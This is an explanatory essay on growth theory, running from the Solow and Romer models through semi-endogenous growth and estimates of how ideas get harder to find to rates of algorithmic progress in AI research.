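# Technological progress in growth models, and whether AI that improves AI could raise the limit on economic growth

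## The Solow model and its limit on growth

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists mostly measure it by output per person, which is close to average income. The growth rate is the change in a quantity over a year divided by the quantity itself. Small differences in this rate compound into large differences in income. At 2% growth a year, income per person doubles in about 35 years, while at 1% it takes about 70.

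Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain this rate, usually with a few equations for a whole economy. Output per person can rise because each person has more capital to work with (machines, buildings and other equipment that people make in order to produce other things), or because better technology lets the same equipment and labour produce more. On the standard account, capital has diminishing returns, so lasting growth has to come from technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which artificial intelligence (AI) does the work of producing goods, and others in which it does the research that improves technology. Growth speeds up in many of these models. To explain why, this section begins with a model in which technology improves at a rate that nobody inside the model controls.

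That model grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier one. Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 had asked when an economy can grow steadily, and both treated the capital–output ratio, the amount of capital used to produce each unit of output, as a technical constant. If the ratio is three, a country that saves 12% of its income expands its capital and output by 4% a year, and a country that saves 24% expands them by 8%. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, found this hard to believe. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled two objections. Steady growth required the saving rate, the capital–output ratio and the growth of the labour force to match by luck, so most economies should have spent their history in long periods of worsening unemployment or worsening labour shortage. And a poor country with workers to spare could apparently double its growth by doubling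 its saving, which he had found implausible for reasons he could no longer quite remember.

In 1956, Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* kept nearly all of the Harrod–Domar set-up but dropped the assumption that capital and labour combine only in fixed proportions. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same model that year (Dimand and Spencer, 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*), and it is often called the Solow–Swan model.

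### Production and diminishing returns

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The usual choice, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between zero and one, and the examples here set it at 0.4. The labour force is a constant fraction of the population throughout, so output per worker and output per person grow at the same rate.

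The two exponents add up to one, so the function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. For example, a second factory with a second crew makes as much as the first. Solow noted that this amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, that people cannot increase.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In the Cobb–Douglas function, α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, so with α = 0.4, 1% more capital alone raises output by 0.4%. In competitive markets, α is also capital's share of income. Each unit of an input earns its marginal product, which is the extra output that one more unit would bring. Capital's marginal product is αY/K, so the owners of all K units receive αY, a fraction α of all income. Economists can't observe α directly, but they can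 estimate it from national accounts, which contain figures on who earns what.

Capital has diminishing returns because α is less than one. If labour and technology are held fixed, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of 32%. A second doubling raises output by another 32% but requires twice as many new machines as the first. Ten times the capital yields about two and a half times the output. Each doubling reduces the marginal product of capital by about a third.

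### Why capital per person stops rising

The model's other equation describes how the capital stock changes:

dK/dt = sY − δK

People save and invest a fraction s of output, a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year, and the population grows at a rate n. Textbooks include δ, but Solow's 1956 paper does not, because it defines output as what remains after replacing worn-out capital.

Now take technology as fixed and look at capital per person, k = K/L. Output per person is A k^α, and

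dk/dt = s A k^α − (n + δ) k

The first term is new investment per person. The second is the investment needed to keep k constant by replacing worn-out equipment and equipping the people added by population growth. When k doubles, the second term doubles but the first rises by only 32%. So even if new investment is much larger at first, the second term eventually catches up, and k stops rising. If k starts above that point, new investment is too small to maintain it, and k gradually falls.

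Economists call the resting point a steady state. Setting dk/dt to zero gives output per person there:

y* = A^(1/(1−α)) [s/(n+δ)]^(α/(1−α))

From then on, total output grows at the same rate as the population, n, and output per person stays constant. Saving more gives a country more machines and a higher level of output per person, but that level would still stop rising even if the country invested its entire income.

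This holds only if diminishing returns are strong enough. In one of the examples in the same paper, Solow showed a case where they are not: machines can produce some output without labour, and the marginal product of capital never falls below a certain floor. If saving is high enough, capital and income per person then rise for ever without any improvement in technology. Trammell and Korinek point out that this does not fit past growth well, because capital's share of income would have to climb towards 100%, whereas the split between wages and capital income in industrial countries has been roughly constant. The case cannot arise with the Cobb–Douglas function, but it matters again once machines can replace labour in all kinds of work.

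### Growth when technology improves

Let A grow at a constant rate g_A. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and an exponent turns into a multiplier. The production function therefore becomes

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1−α) n

Dividing the capital equation by K gives g_K = s(Y/K) − δ. Capital can grow at a constant rate only if the ratio Y/K is constant, which means that output and capital grow equally fast. This is balanced growth, and the economy converges to it from any starting point with some capital in it. Replacing g_K by g_Y and collecting terms leaves

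g_Y − n = g_A/(1−α)

On the left is the growth of output per person. On the right there is no saving rate, no depreciation and no population growth.

The factor 1/(1−α) appears because better technology works twice. It raises output directly. People then save part of the extra output, which adds to capital, which raises output again. At α = 0.4 the factor is 1.67. Diminishing returns have not gone away in the meantime. Accumulation keeps pushing output per unit of capital down, and technology pushes it up at the same speed. (The 1956 paper has the right rate for capital, but it prints too low a rate for output, leaving out the direct effect of technology and counting only the effect that runs through capital.)

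For example, if population grows at 1% a year, capital depreciates at 5% and technology improves at 1.2%, then output per person grows at 1.2%/0.6 = 2% a year and total output at 3%. If people save 20% of income, the capital stock settles at 2.5 times annual output, which is the saving rate divided by the sum of population growth (1%), growth in output per person (2%) and depreciation (5%).

### Level effects and growth effects

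Suppose this economy doubles its saving rate to 40% and keeps it there. Investment immediately doubles, and capital starts growing at 11% a year instead of 3%. Growth of output per person rises from 2% to 5.2%. But as capital grows relative to output, the same saving rate increases capital by a smaller percentage each year, and growth of output per person falls back toward 2%.

| Years after saving doubles | Capital–output ratio | Income per person, compared with the old path | Growth of income per person |
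|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | the same | 5.2% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 31% higher | 3.1% |
| 29 | 4.4 | 45% higher | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4.8 | 54% higher | 2.2% |
| In the long run | 5.0 | 59% higher | 2.0% |

In the steady state, income per person varies with s^(α/(1−α)), so doubling s eventually multiplies income by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Each year the capital–output ratio closes a fraction (1−α)(n+g+δ) of the remaining gap, where g is the growth of output per person. Here that fraction is 0.6 × 8%, or 4.8%, so half the adjustment takes a little over 14 years. Consumption immediately drops by a quarter, since people now consume 60% of income instead of 80%, but it ends up about 19% above its old path.

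A change of this kind is a level effect, meaning that income ends up on a higher path parallel to the old one. A growth effect makes the path steeper. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, writes that higher investment shifts the level of the trend but not its slope, and that no policy can raise the long-run growth rate in this model unless it changes the rate of technological progress.

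If the economy instead keeps saving at 20% but its technology improves at 1.5% a year, long-run growth per person rises from 2% to 2.5%. Income per person takes about a century to match the 59% gain from higher saving. After two centuries, it is about 2.6 times what it would have been without the faster technological progress, and the gap is still widening.

In practice, level effects and growth effects are easy to confuse. An observer with fifteen years of data on the high-saving economy would see growth between 3% and 5% and might well conclude that the economy had a new long-run growth rate. An improvement in technology can also have only a level effect. An invention that raises A once by 10% lifts income per person by about 17% when capital has caught up, and then growth returns to its earlier rate. Long-run growth in income per person changes only if the growth rate of A rises permanently.

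### Technology from outside the model

In the 1956 paper, technology is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model. Solow multiplied the production function by a factor, A, that grows at a constant rate. Nobody in the model does research, and nothing anyone does changes how fast A grows. Long-run growth in income therefore depends on a single variable that the model does not explain, which critics have complained about ever since.

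Solow conceded part of the complaint. But exogenous technological progress need not be constant, erratic or mysterious. It may speed up or slow down for reasons that are clear to a historian but aren't in the equations. Solow wrote that nobody could have meant to deny that progress depends at least partly on the economy, since firms spend money on innovation and patents reward them for it. The difficulty was finding a useful way to put this dependence in an equation. Solow thought that in the 1950s and 1960s it would have seemed rash to assume a simple link between the resources a society spends on research and the growth of its productivity.

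If technology improves at a given rate, output per person eventually grows at that rate divided by 1−α, regardless of the saving rate. The model can't be used to predict whether more research would make technology improve faster, because it takes the rate of improvement as given.

### Measuring the part that capital does not explain

A year later Solow turned the production function to measurement, in an article with the title *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. The method, now known as growth accounting, starts from a rearrangement of the growth equation:

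g_A = (growth of output per hour) − α × (growth of capital per hour)

Statistics record the growth of output and capital. To estimate α, Solow used the payments that capital and labour receive as a guide to their marginal products, so the accounts give the slope of the production function as well as points on it. The growth that remains after subtracting capital's contribution is the residual, also called growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and it is the usual measure of growth in A.

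Output per hour of work in the United States doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow found that about one-eighth of the increase came from more capital per hour and the other seven-eighths from "technical change in the broadest sense". This startled him, because he had expected capital to account for more.

Growth accounting understates technology's part in growth because it records what accompanied growth each year, not how much of the capital would exist without the technology. In the worked example, where output and capital per person both grow at 2%, the method attributes 0.8 percentage points of output growth to capital and 1.2 to technology. Yet capital per person in that economy would not grow at all if technology did not improve.

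A more damaging objection on the other side is as old as the method. In *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, Abramovitz (1956) had just made a similar calculation over a longer period. American net product per head roughly quadrupled from the decade 1869–78 to the decade 1944–53, or 1.9% a year. Hours of work per head fell slightly and capital per head about tripled. An index combining the two, with labour weighted three to one, rose by some 14%. Productivity had to account for nearly all the remaining growth. Since economists knew little about what makes productivity rise, Abramovitz called its large contribution "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

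The phrase has stuck because a residual does contain everything the statistician failed to measure. Abramovitz listed several candidates. Conventional figures for capital left out spending on health, education and research. Counting hours did not capture the shift of employment towards people in their most productive years. Some of the gain could come from scale, if a larger economy is more efficient because of its size. The choice of weights also mattered. With weights from the 1870s, inputs rose by 44%, though productivity still accounted for most of the growth.

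Later work split the residual into separate sources of growth. Solow considered Edward Denison's the most careful. Total US output grew by 3.1% a year from 1929 to 1982, and Denison attributed 25% of that growth to more labour, 16% to better-educated labour, 12% to capital, 11% to workers and equipment moving into more productive uses, 11% to economies of scale, and 34% to the growth of knowledge. These shares add up to 109% because other influences reduced growth, offsetting the extra 9%. Output per person employed grew by 1.7% a year, with education accounting for 30% of that growth and knowledge for 64%. Solow regarded the figure for scale as very insecure, and asked readers to treat all the estimates as a guide to orders of magnitude.

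At that level of precision, the two accounts agree that capital's direct contribution is small. They differ on how much of the remainder to count as technology. Denison attributes a little over 1% of growth a year to advancing knowledge. Solow's residual would be about 1.5% a year over the earlier period, but it includes schooling and much else. An estimate of TFP growth is therefore only a rough proxy for the rate of invention.

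The line between capital and technology may also be blurred, because much new technology arrives inside new machines. Solow built a model around that idea in the late 1950s and expected it to fit the data better, but Denison concluded that it explained nothing extra. Edward Wolff later found that, among seven rich countries between 1880 and 1979, the ones that invested fastest also had the fastest TFP growth. Solow liked this evidence but warned that it could equally mean that fast technical progress makes investment more profitable. Either way, faster investment would affect how quickly an economy takes up existing technology but would not change its long-run growth rate.

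### An early attempt to explain A

Kenneth Arrow thought the residual was too large for economists to keep treating technology as a function of time alone. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), he wrote that a theory that depends so heavily on an unexplained variable is "hardly intellectually satisfactory". He also argued that projecting a trend is a confession of ignorance and gives a government nothing to act on.

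Arrow proposed instead that people learn from experience in production. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, traces the idea partly to an engineer, T. P. Wright, who found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type is proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of the number built cuts the hours per airframe by about a fifth. Arrow applied this to the whole economy, so that technology improves as a by-product of producing and investing.

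This explains some of A, but Solow judged that it didn't significantly change the model's basic propositions. A simple version shows why. Suppose experience builds up with the capital stock, so that A = K^η, and that α + η < 1. The same steps as before then give long-run growth per person of ηn/(1−α−η). Learning weakens diminishing returns but doesn't eliminate them, and the saving rate still doesn't affect long-run growth. Growth now depends on population growth instead of g_A, so if the population stops growing, income per person eventually stops growing too. For people's choices to determine the rate of progress, a model must include research as a separate activity that uses resources.

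### The growth limit and the American record

The growth limit, or growth ceiling, of a model is the highest growth rate of output per person that the model can sustain indefinitely. In Solow's model it is g_A/(1−α), or 2% a year in the worked example. Growth can exceed the limit for decades, as it did after saving doubled, but eventually falls back to it. The level of income has no cap, and at 2% a year it doubles every 35 years. In the model, only faster improvement in technology or a larger α could raise the growth limit permanently. A larger α is one way to represent machines taking over work from people.

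The United States is the usual benchmark for how large the limit is in practice. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts growth in US income per person at roughly 2% a year, stable for 150 years, which is enough to raise it about twentyfold over that period. Abramovitz's figure of 1.9% for the first half of the period is consistent with this. The worked example uses a g_A of 1.2% because that gives 2% growth when α is 0.4.

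A steady record does not prove that the limit is 2%, because a long series of level effects can look like a growth rate. Better education is probably one source of such effects. In Denison's figures, it added about half a percentage point a year to output per worker for half a century, but that contribution would end when average schooling stopped rising. The steady record also comes from industrial economies. Trammell and Korinek compare it with output per person for the world as a whole since 1500, where the growth rate has clearly risen over the centuries as one country after another industrialised.

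## Research as a source of growth

In Solow's model technology improves at a rate the model takes as given, and in Arrow's it improves as a by-product of investment. Around 1990 economists began to model research as paid work. In these models some people are paid to look for better ways to produce things, and an equation gives how much they discover. The growth rate then depends on how many people do this work. The models all assume that many people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine.

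### Why an idea differs from a machine

A machine is a rival good because two crews can't use the same lathe at once. Ideas are non-rival, so any number of people can use the same idea at once without leaving less for others. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a spreadsheet. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once.

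Knowledge in a person's head does not count as an idea in this sense. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, each can be in only one place at a time, and the skill is lost when the person dies. A design costs almost nothing to copy and remains usable after its inventor dies, so the stock of designs, unlike any one person's skill, can grow without bound.

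Solow's production function has constant returns to the rival inputs, capital and labour, because a second factory can use the same blueprints as the first. If the stock of ideas, A, doubles along with capital and labour, output quadruples, so returns to all three together are increasing.

Romer gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. Suppose 10,000 hours of engineering yield the design for a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers would double output with no further engineering. If the firm also doubled the engineering hours, and so designed a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs.

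Income per person depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, so adding people to an economy leaves fewer machines for each person but does not reduce the ideas each can use.

### Who pays for research

Increasing returns make it hard to explain how inventors could be paid, because in competitive markets the payments to capital and labour already use up all output. Solow and Arrow avoided the problem by making technology free for everyone to use, so no firm in their models has a reason to spend money on research.

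In Romer's model, firms pay for research because market power lets them profit from it. A design is non-rival, but its owner can stop other firms from making the product, for example with a patent. Researchers sell their designs to firms, and each firm becomes the only producer of one new type of capital good, which it sells for more than it costs to make. Firms bid for a design until its price equals the present value of the profits it will bring, so a design that earns a profit π every year sells for π/i, where i is the interest rate.

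The price of designs determines what a researcher earns. Skilled people can also work in manufacturing, and they move between the two occupations until the pay is equal. The number who end up in research determines the growth rate. A lower interest rate makes future profits worth more today, which raises the price of designs and draws people into research. A research subsidy also draws people in, by raising researchers' pay. Joining two countries' markets raises growth as well, since each design then has more buyers and each researcher has more designs to learn from.

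A patent on a widget stops others from producing the widget, but anyone may read the patent and use what they learn to invent something else. Inventors receive nothing when others learn from their work in this way, and Romer concluded that a market economy does too little research.

New goods never make old ones obsolete in Romer's model, but they do in the one Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built in 1992. Each innovation is a better version of an existing product, and the innovator takes over the market until someone else improves on it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had called this process creative destruction. The prospect of losing the market discourages research, but growth can continue anyway (VoxEU 2025). There can also be too much research in the model, because part of an innovator's reward is profit taken from the previous leader, which is no gain to society.

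In this version, technology advances up a ladder of separate improvements. If each improvement raises productivity by 10% and one arrives every five years, A grows at about 1.9% a year. With a fixed number of researchers, improvements arrive at a steady average pace, so growth is exponential. Romer reaches the same result from an equation in which the growth rate of A is proportional to the skilled labour in research. In both models, people's choices can permanently affect the growth rate only if this proportionality holds however advanced technology becomes.

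### The idea production function

A more general equation leaves that open:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function. The left side is the amount of new technology per year, R is research effort (the number of researchers, in the simplest case), and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much in a year. If it is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because many of them are working toward the same discoveries.

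The exponent on A captures what existing knowledge does to the search for more. Earlier discoveries help, as calculus and computers have, but the easiest discoveries may already be gone. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, as in Romer's model and, in effect, Aghion and Howitt's, a 1% improvement takes the same research effort whatever the level of technology. If β is positive, each further 1% takes more effort than the last. If β is between zero and one, past knowledge still makes researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep up with the growing size of a 1% improvement. If β is above one, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder.

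Now hold research effort fixed. If technology grows at a rate g_0 at the start, the solution for any β other than zero is

(A/A_0)^β = 1 + β g_0 t

where A_0 is the starting level and t is the number of years. The table gives the time technology needs to double, starting from growth of 1.29% a year in each case.

| β | Growth with research effort fixed | First doubling of A | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
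| 3.1 | fades | 189 years | 1,624 years | about 13,900 years |
| 0 | exponential | 54 years | 54 years | 54 years |
| −0.5 | explosive | 45 years | 32 years | 23 years |

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls towards zero. Technology still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If β is zero, every doubling takes the same time.

With β below zero, discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that growth speeds up even with a constant number of researchers. In the example, each doubling of A takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 155 years, at the end of which the equation gives an infinite value for A. This is called explosive, or hyperbolic, growth. Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity. No real economy could follow the equation all the way, so something the equation leaves out would have to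 limit growth first.

Steady growth from a fixed research workforce therefore requires β to be exactly zero. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

### More researchers without faster growth

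Romer also assumed a constant population. If β is zero and the number of researchers grows, the growth rate must rise too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones pointed out that the growth rate had not risen as the number of researchers grew.

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) compared the number of scientists and engineers in research and development with productivity growth in four countries. In the United States, the number rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, and it also rose strongly in France and Germany. Productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

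A longer series also suggests that growth has not sped up. A straight trend fitted to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, gives a forecast only about 5% too high. The comparison is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in annual growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 includes a rise of as much as 1.9 percentage points. But with β = 0 and λ = 1, five times as many researchers should make technology grow five times as fast, which would have raised income growth from about 2% a year to about 10%, a much larger increase than the interval allows.

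Researchers in one country also use ideas from others, so a single country may be the wrong unit for testing the equation. But combining countries leaves the same problem, because research effort rose in all four and therefore in any total of them. Some other change could have offset the increase by coincidence, but it would have had to grow exponentially for decades.

Jones proposed instead that β is greater than zero. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival account, in which a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the research effort on each one stays the same.

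### Growth that depends on growth in research

If β is positive, technology can still grow at a constant rate, provided that research effort keeps growing. For g_A to be constant, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and the second at β g_A. Setting them equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

where r stands for the returns to research. If technology grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than extra research can make up for, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth picks up.

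If β = 3.1 and λ = 1, then r is 0.32, and research effort that grows at 4% a year makes technology grow at 1.29% a year. With α = 0.4, capital accumulation raises growth in income per person to about 2.2% a year.

Suppose research effort stays at its current level. The solution above then gives g_A = g_0/(1 + β g_0 t). Since β g_0 is 4%, the growth rate of technology halves to about 0.65% in 25 years and falls to 0.26% after a century. Technology still improves by 68% over that century, but it would have more than tripled if research effort had kept growing as before.

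If the number of researchers instead doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at 4% a year, growth in technology immediately doubles, to 2.6%. After ten years, half of the increase in the growth rate has gone. After 25 years, technology is 17% above its old path, and in the long run it is 25% above (2^(1/3.1) = 1.25), with the growth rate back at 1.29%. This is a level effect, like that of a higher saving rate in Solow's model. The two calculations are consistent, because research effort that grows at 4% a year doubles about every 17 years, and if each doubling raises technology by 25%, technology grows by 1.3% a year.

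Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, put this equation into Romer's model. Firms still do research for profit, and technological progress is still determined within the model. But a subsidy that moves people into research now raises the level of income, not the long-run growth rate. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. In them, policy can no longer make a country grow faster forever, which was the possibility that had made the new growth theory exciting. Jones thought this might fit the data, since nothing in a century of American history seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently.

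### Population growth and the growth limit

Research effort can grow because there are more people or because a larger share of them do research. The share cannot pass 100%, so with human researchers R eventually grows no faster than the population. The growth limit of the model is therefore

g_Y − n = r n/(1−α)

With population growth of 1% a year and the values above, technology grows at 0.32% a year and income per person at 0.54%. In Solow's model, faster population growth lowers income per person because it leaves each worker with less capital. But in the semi-endogenous model it raises the long-run growth rate, because everyone can use the ideas that additional researchers produce.

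The relevant population is the combined population of all the places where people produce ideas that others can use. As Jones notes, nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through its own researchers' ideas. A country's economy can keep growing by using ideas from abroad even if its population is shrinking.

Making researchers better could in principle substitute for adding more of them. But twenty years of education makes a person more productive by a fixed amount, and the next generation has to start from the beginning. For education alone to sustain exponential growth, a year of school would have to teach twice as much to a child whose parents know twice as much. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

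Critics can make the same complaint about the semi-endogenous model. Exponential growth always requires some quantity that increases in proportion to itself, and Jones has moved this requirement from ideas to population. He argues that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas there is no comparable reason to expect knowledge to grow this way. But the idea production function does not require R to consist of people, so population growth sets the limit only because people do the research.

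### Why recent growth has been above the limit

If the limit is so low, American growth of 2% a year needs explaining. Jones divides growth in income per person since the 1950s into several sources:

- the rising share of people in research, 0.7 percentage points a year
- education, 0.5
- better use of talent and other resources, 0.3
- population growth, working through the number of researchers, 0.3
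- a larger share of the population in employment, 0.2

Only the contribution of population growth can last indefinitely. The others come from shares and averages that must at some point stop rising, so Jones concludes that growth could eventually fall from 2% to 0.3% a year. His figure is lower than the 0.54% above because he measures technology by how much it multiplies labour, which already includes the response of capital, and assumes that this measure rises by a third of a percent for each 1% increase in researchers.

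The split is rough, as Jones says. He estimates that new ideas contributed one percentage point a year in total, assumes returns of one-third, and subtracts the part due to a labour force growing at 1%. The remainder implies that the share of people in research rose by 2% a year. Direct counts give a similar rate. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, which is about 2.6% a year. However, official counts miss a good deal of research, such as much of the work of starting a new firm.

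Research effort may already be growing more slowly. In the rich countries of the OECD, research employment grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% from 2003 to 2018. In the worked example, a permanent slowdown of that size would reduce long-run growth in technology from 1.3% to 0.9% a year. Including China and Russia nearly removes the slowdown, but some Chinese research in those years was aimed at catching up with existing technology.

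The number of researchers could also still grow a great deal. By the OECD's count, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were researchers, or one or two in every thousand. Jones calculates that income would end up 44% higher if economic development in China, India and elsewhere tripled that number, and 91% higher if the number rose sevenfold. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, so removing the barriers they face would add more researchers. The resulting income gains are all level effects, though they could take a century or longer to appear in full.

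### What happens if the population falls

In the semi-endogenous model, technology keeps improving for ever if the population is constant, though the rate of improvement gradually slows. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that if a falling population makes the number of researchers shrink at a constant percentage rate, technology approaches a ceiling and income per person stops rising, while the population falls towards zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result.

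If the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year, all the research it ever does will add up to what today's workforce would do in a hundred years. With λ = 1, A therefore never exceeds the level that constant research effort would reach in a century, which in the worked example is 68% above today's level.

Jones starts from growth of 1% a year, leaves out capital, and finds that income per person levels off at 60 to 90% above its current level. Income also levels off when β is zero, as in Romer's model, but at 170% above its current level, a gain equal to a century of growth at today's rate.

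Whether this matters depends on fertility. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which put the average at 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.8 in the United States, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The average was 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide, but both had been falling for decades. Jones also examines a version of the model in which people choose how many children to have. If the population shrinks for long enough before a society adopts the best policy, even a planner who cares about future generations may no longer find a return to growth worthwhile.

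These calculations keep the share of people in research constant. If the population fell by 1% a year while that share rose by 1% a year, the number of researchers would stay constant, and technology would keep improving, though ever more slowly, for as long as the share could rise.

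## Measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find

On a balanced path, rearranging the equation g_A = r g_R gives a way to estimate the returns to research:

r = g_A / g_R

So r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The ratio is exact only while technology grows at a constant rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive what happens otherwise. In the notation used here, taking logarithms of the idea production function and differentiating gives

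d(log g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

Dividing g_A by g_R overstates r when growth is slowing, because the left side is then negative, and understates r when growth is speeding up.

Steady growth rates also can't separate λ from β. A world with no duplicated research (λ = 1) and β = 3.1 grows at the same rate as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55, since r is 0.32 in both. The two would differ only in how quickly technology responds to a sudden change in research effort. Most estimates of β assume λ = 1, so they are estimates of 1/r.

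### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper tests the assumption in Romer's model that β is zero, both for the American economy as a whole and for particular technologies.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average wage of college-educated workers. Economists call the result the effective number of researchers. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half of the money goes to equipment. A simple headcount would leave out laboratories and equipment, and would give a technician the same weight as a leading scientist.

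Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by this number. With λ = 1, the idea production function implies that research productivity equals θA^(−β), which falls at the rate βg_A. So β is the yearly rate of decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth rate of technology. This calculation doesn't require steady growth.

In the United States, the effective number of researchers grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth slowed. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, halving every 14 years. TFP grew by about 1.65% a year on average, so β is 5.1/1.65, or 3.1, and r is 1/β, or 0.32. Dividing TFP growth by growth in the number of researchers is simpler, but gives a higher r of 0.38 because TFP growth was slowing over the period.

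For computer chips, the measure of progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Jones puts this growth at a steady 35% a year for four decades. Over that time, research by companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC grew 18-fold. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, even faster than in the whole economy. But technology grew so quickly that β is only about 0.2.

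| Field and period | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r (if λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| US farming, 1970–2007 | farm TFP | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
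| Wheat, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Listed US firms, three decades | sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The crop figures here count only research on the plants themselves. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection lowers β to 3.7 for wheat and makes it negative for cotton, where research productivity then appears to have risen. Cotton is the one clear exception to the general pattern, and the result for a single crop depends heavily on which research is counted.

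In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the number of newly approved drugs with the amount of pharmaceutical research, and found that research productivity fell by about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. For cancer and heart disease, they compared years of life saved with the number of clinical trials and scientific publications. They give no β for new drugs, because a yearly count of approvals doesn't give a level of technology that grows. For listed firms, β lies between 0.9 and 1.8, depending on whether progress is measured by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker.

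The value of r depends on the unit of progress, so the table does not show that chip research is fifteen times as good for the economy as research in general. Measuring chips by the square root of the transistor count, for example, would halve the measured growth rate of technology and lower r from 5 to 2.5, with no change in the history of chips. Only a measure tied to what chips contribute to production can be compared directly with TFP.

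The result for the whole economy also depends somewhat on the wage used to convert spending into a number of researchers. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead of the college wage lowers β from 3.1 to 2.6, which is still far from zero.

### Software

Software matters most for AI research on AI, and r seems to be higher there than in the economy at large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found values near one for chess engines and computer vision. Both fields have long records of progress because chess programs play rated games and vision systems compete on standard sets of images. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) put r between 1.2 and 1.8 for the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

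All these values imply that β is positive in software as well, so progress would still slow if research effort stopped growing. But doubling research effort eventually doubles the technology if r is one, and improves it by 25% if r is 0.32. Whether r is above or below one also affects whether automated research could speed itself up.

In AI, the technology in question is usually algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the computing power (compute) needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new training method reaches last year's results with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

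Other estimates of yearly progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold gain a year for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Estimates that also include later stages of training are higher, at 3.5-fold and tenfold. The table converts these rates into r for two possible growth rates of research effort, assuming all the rates are constant.

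| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
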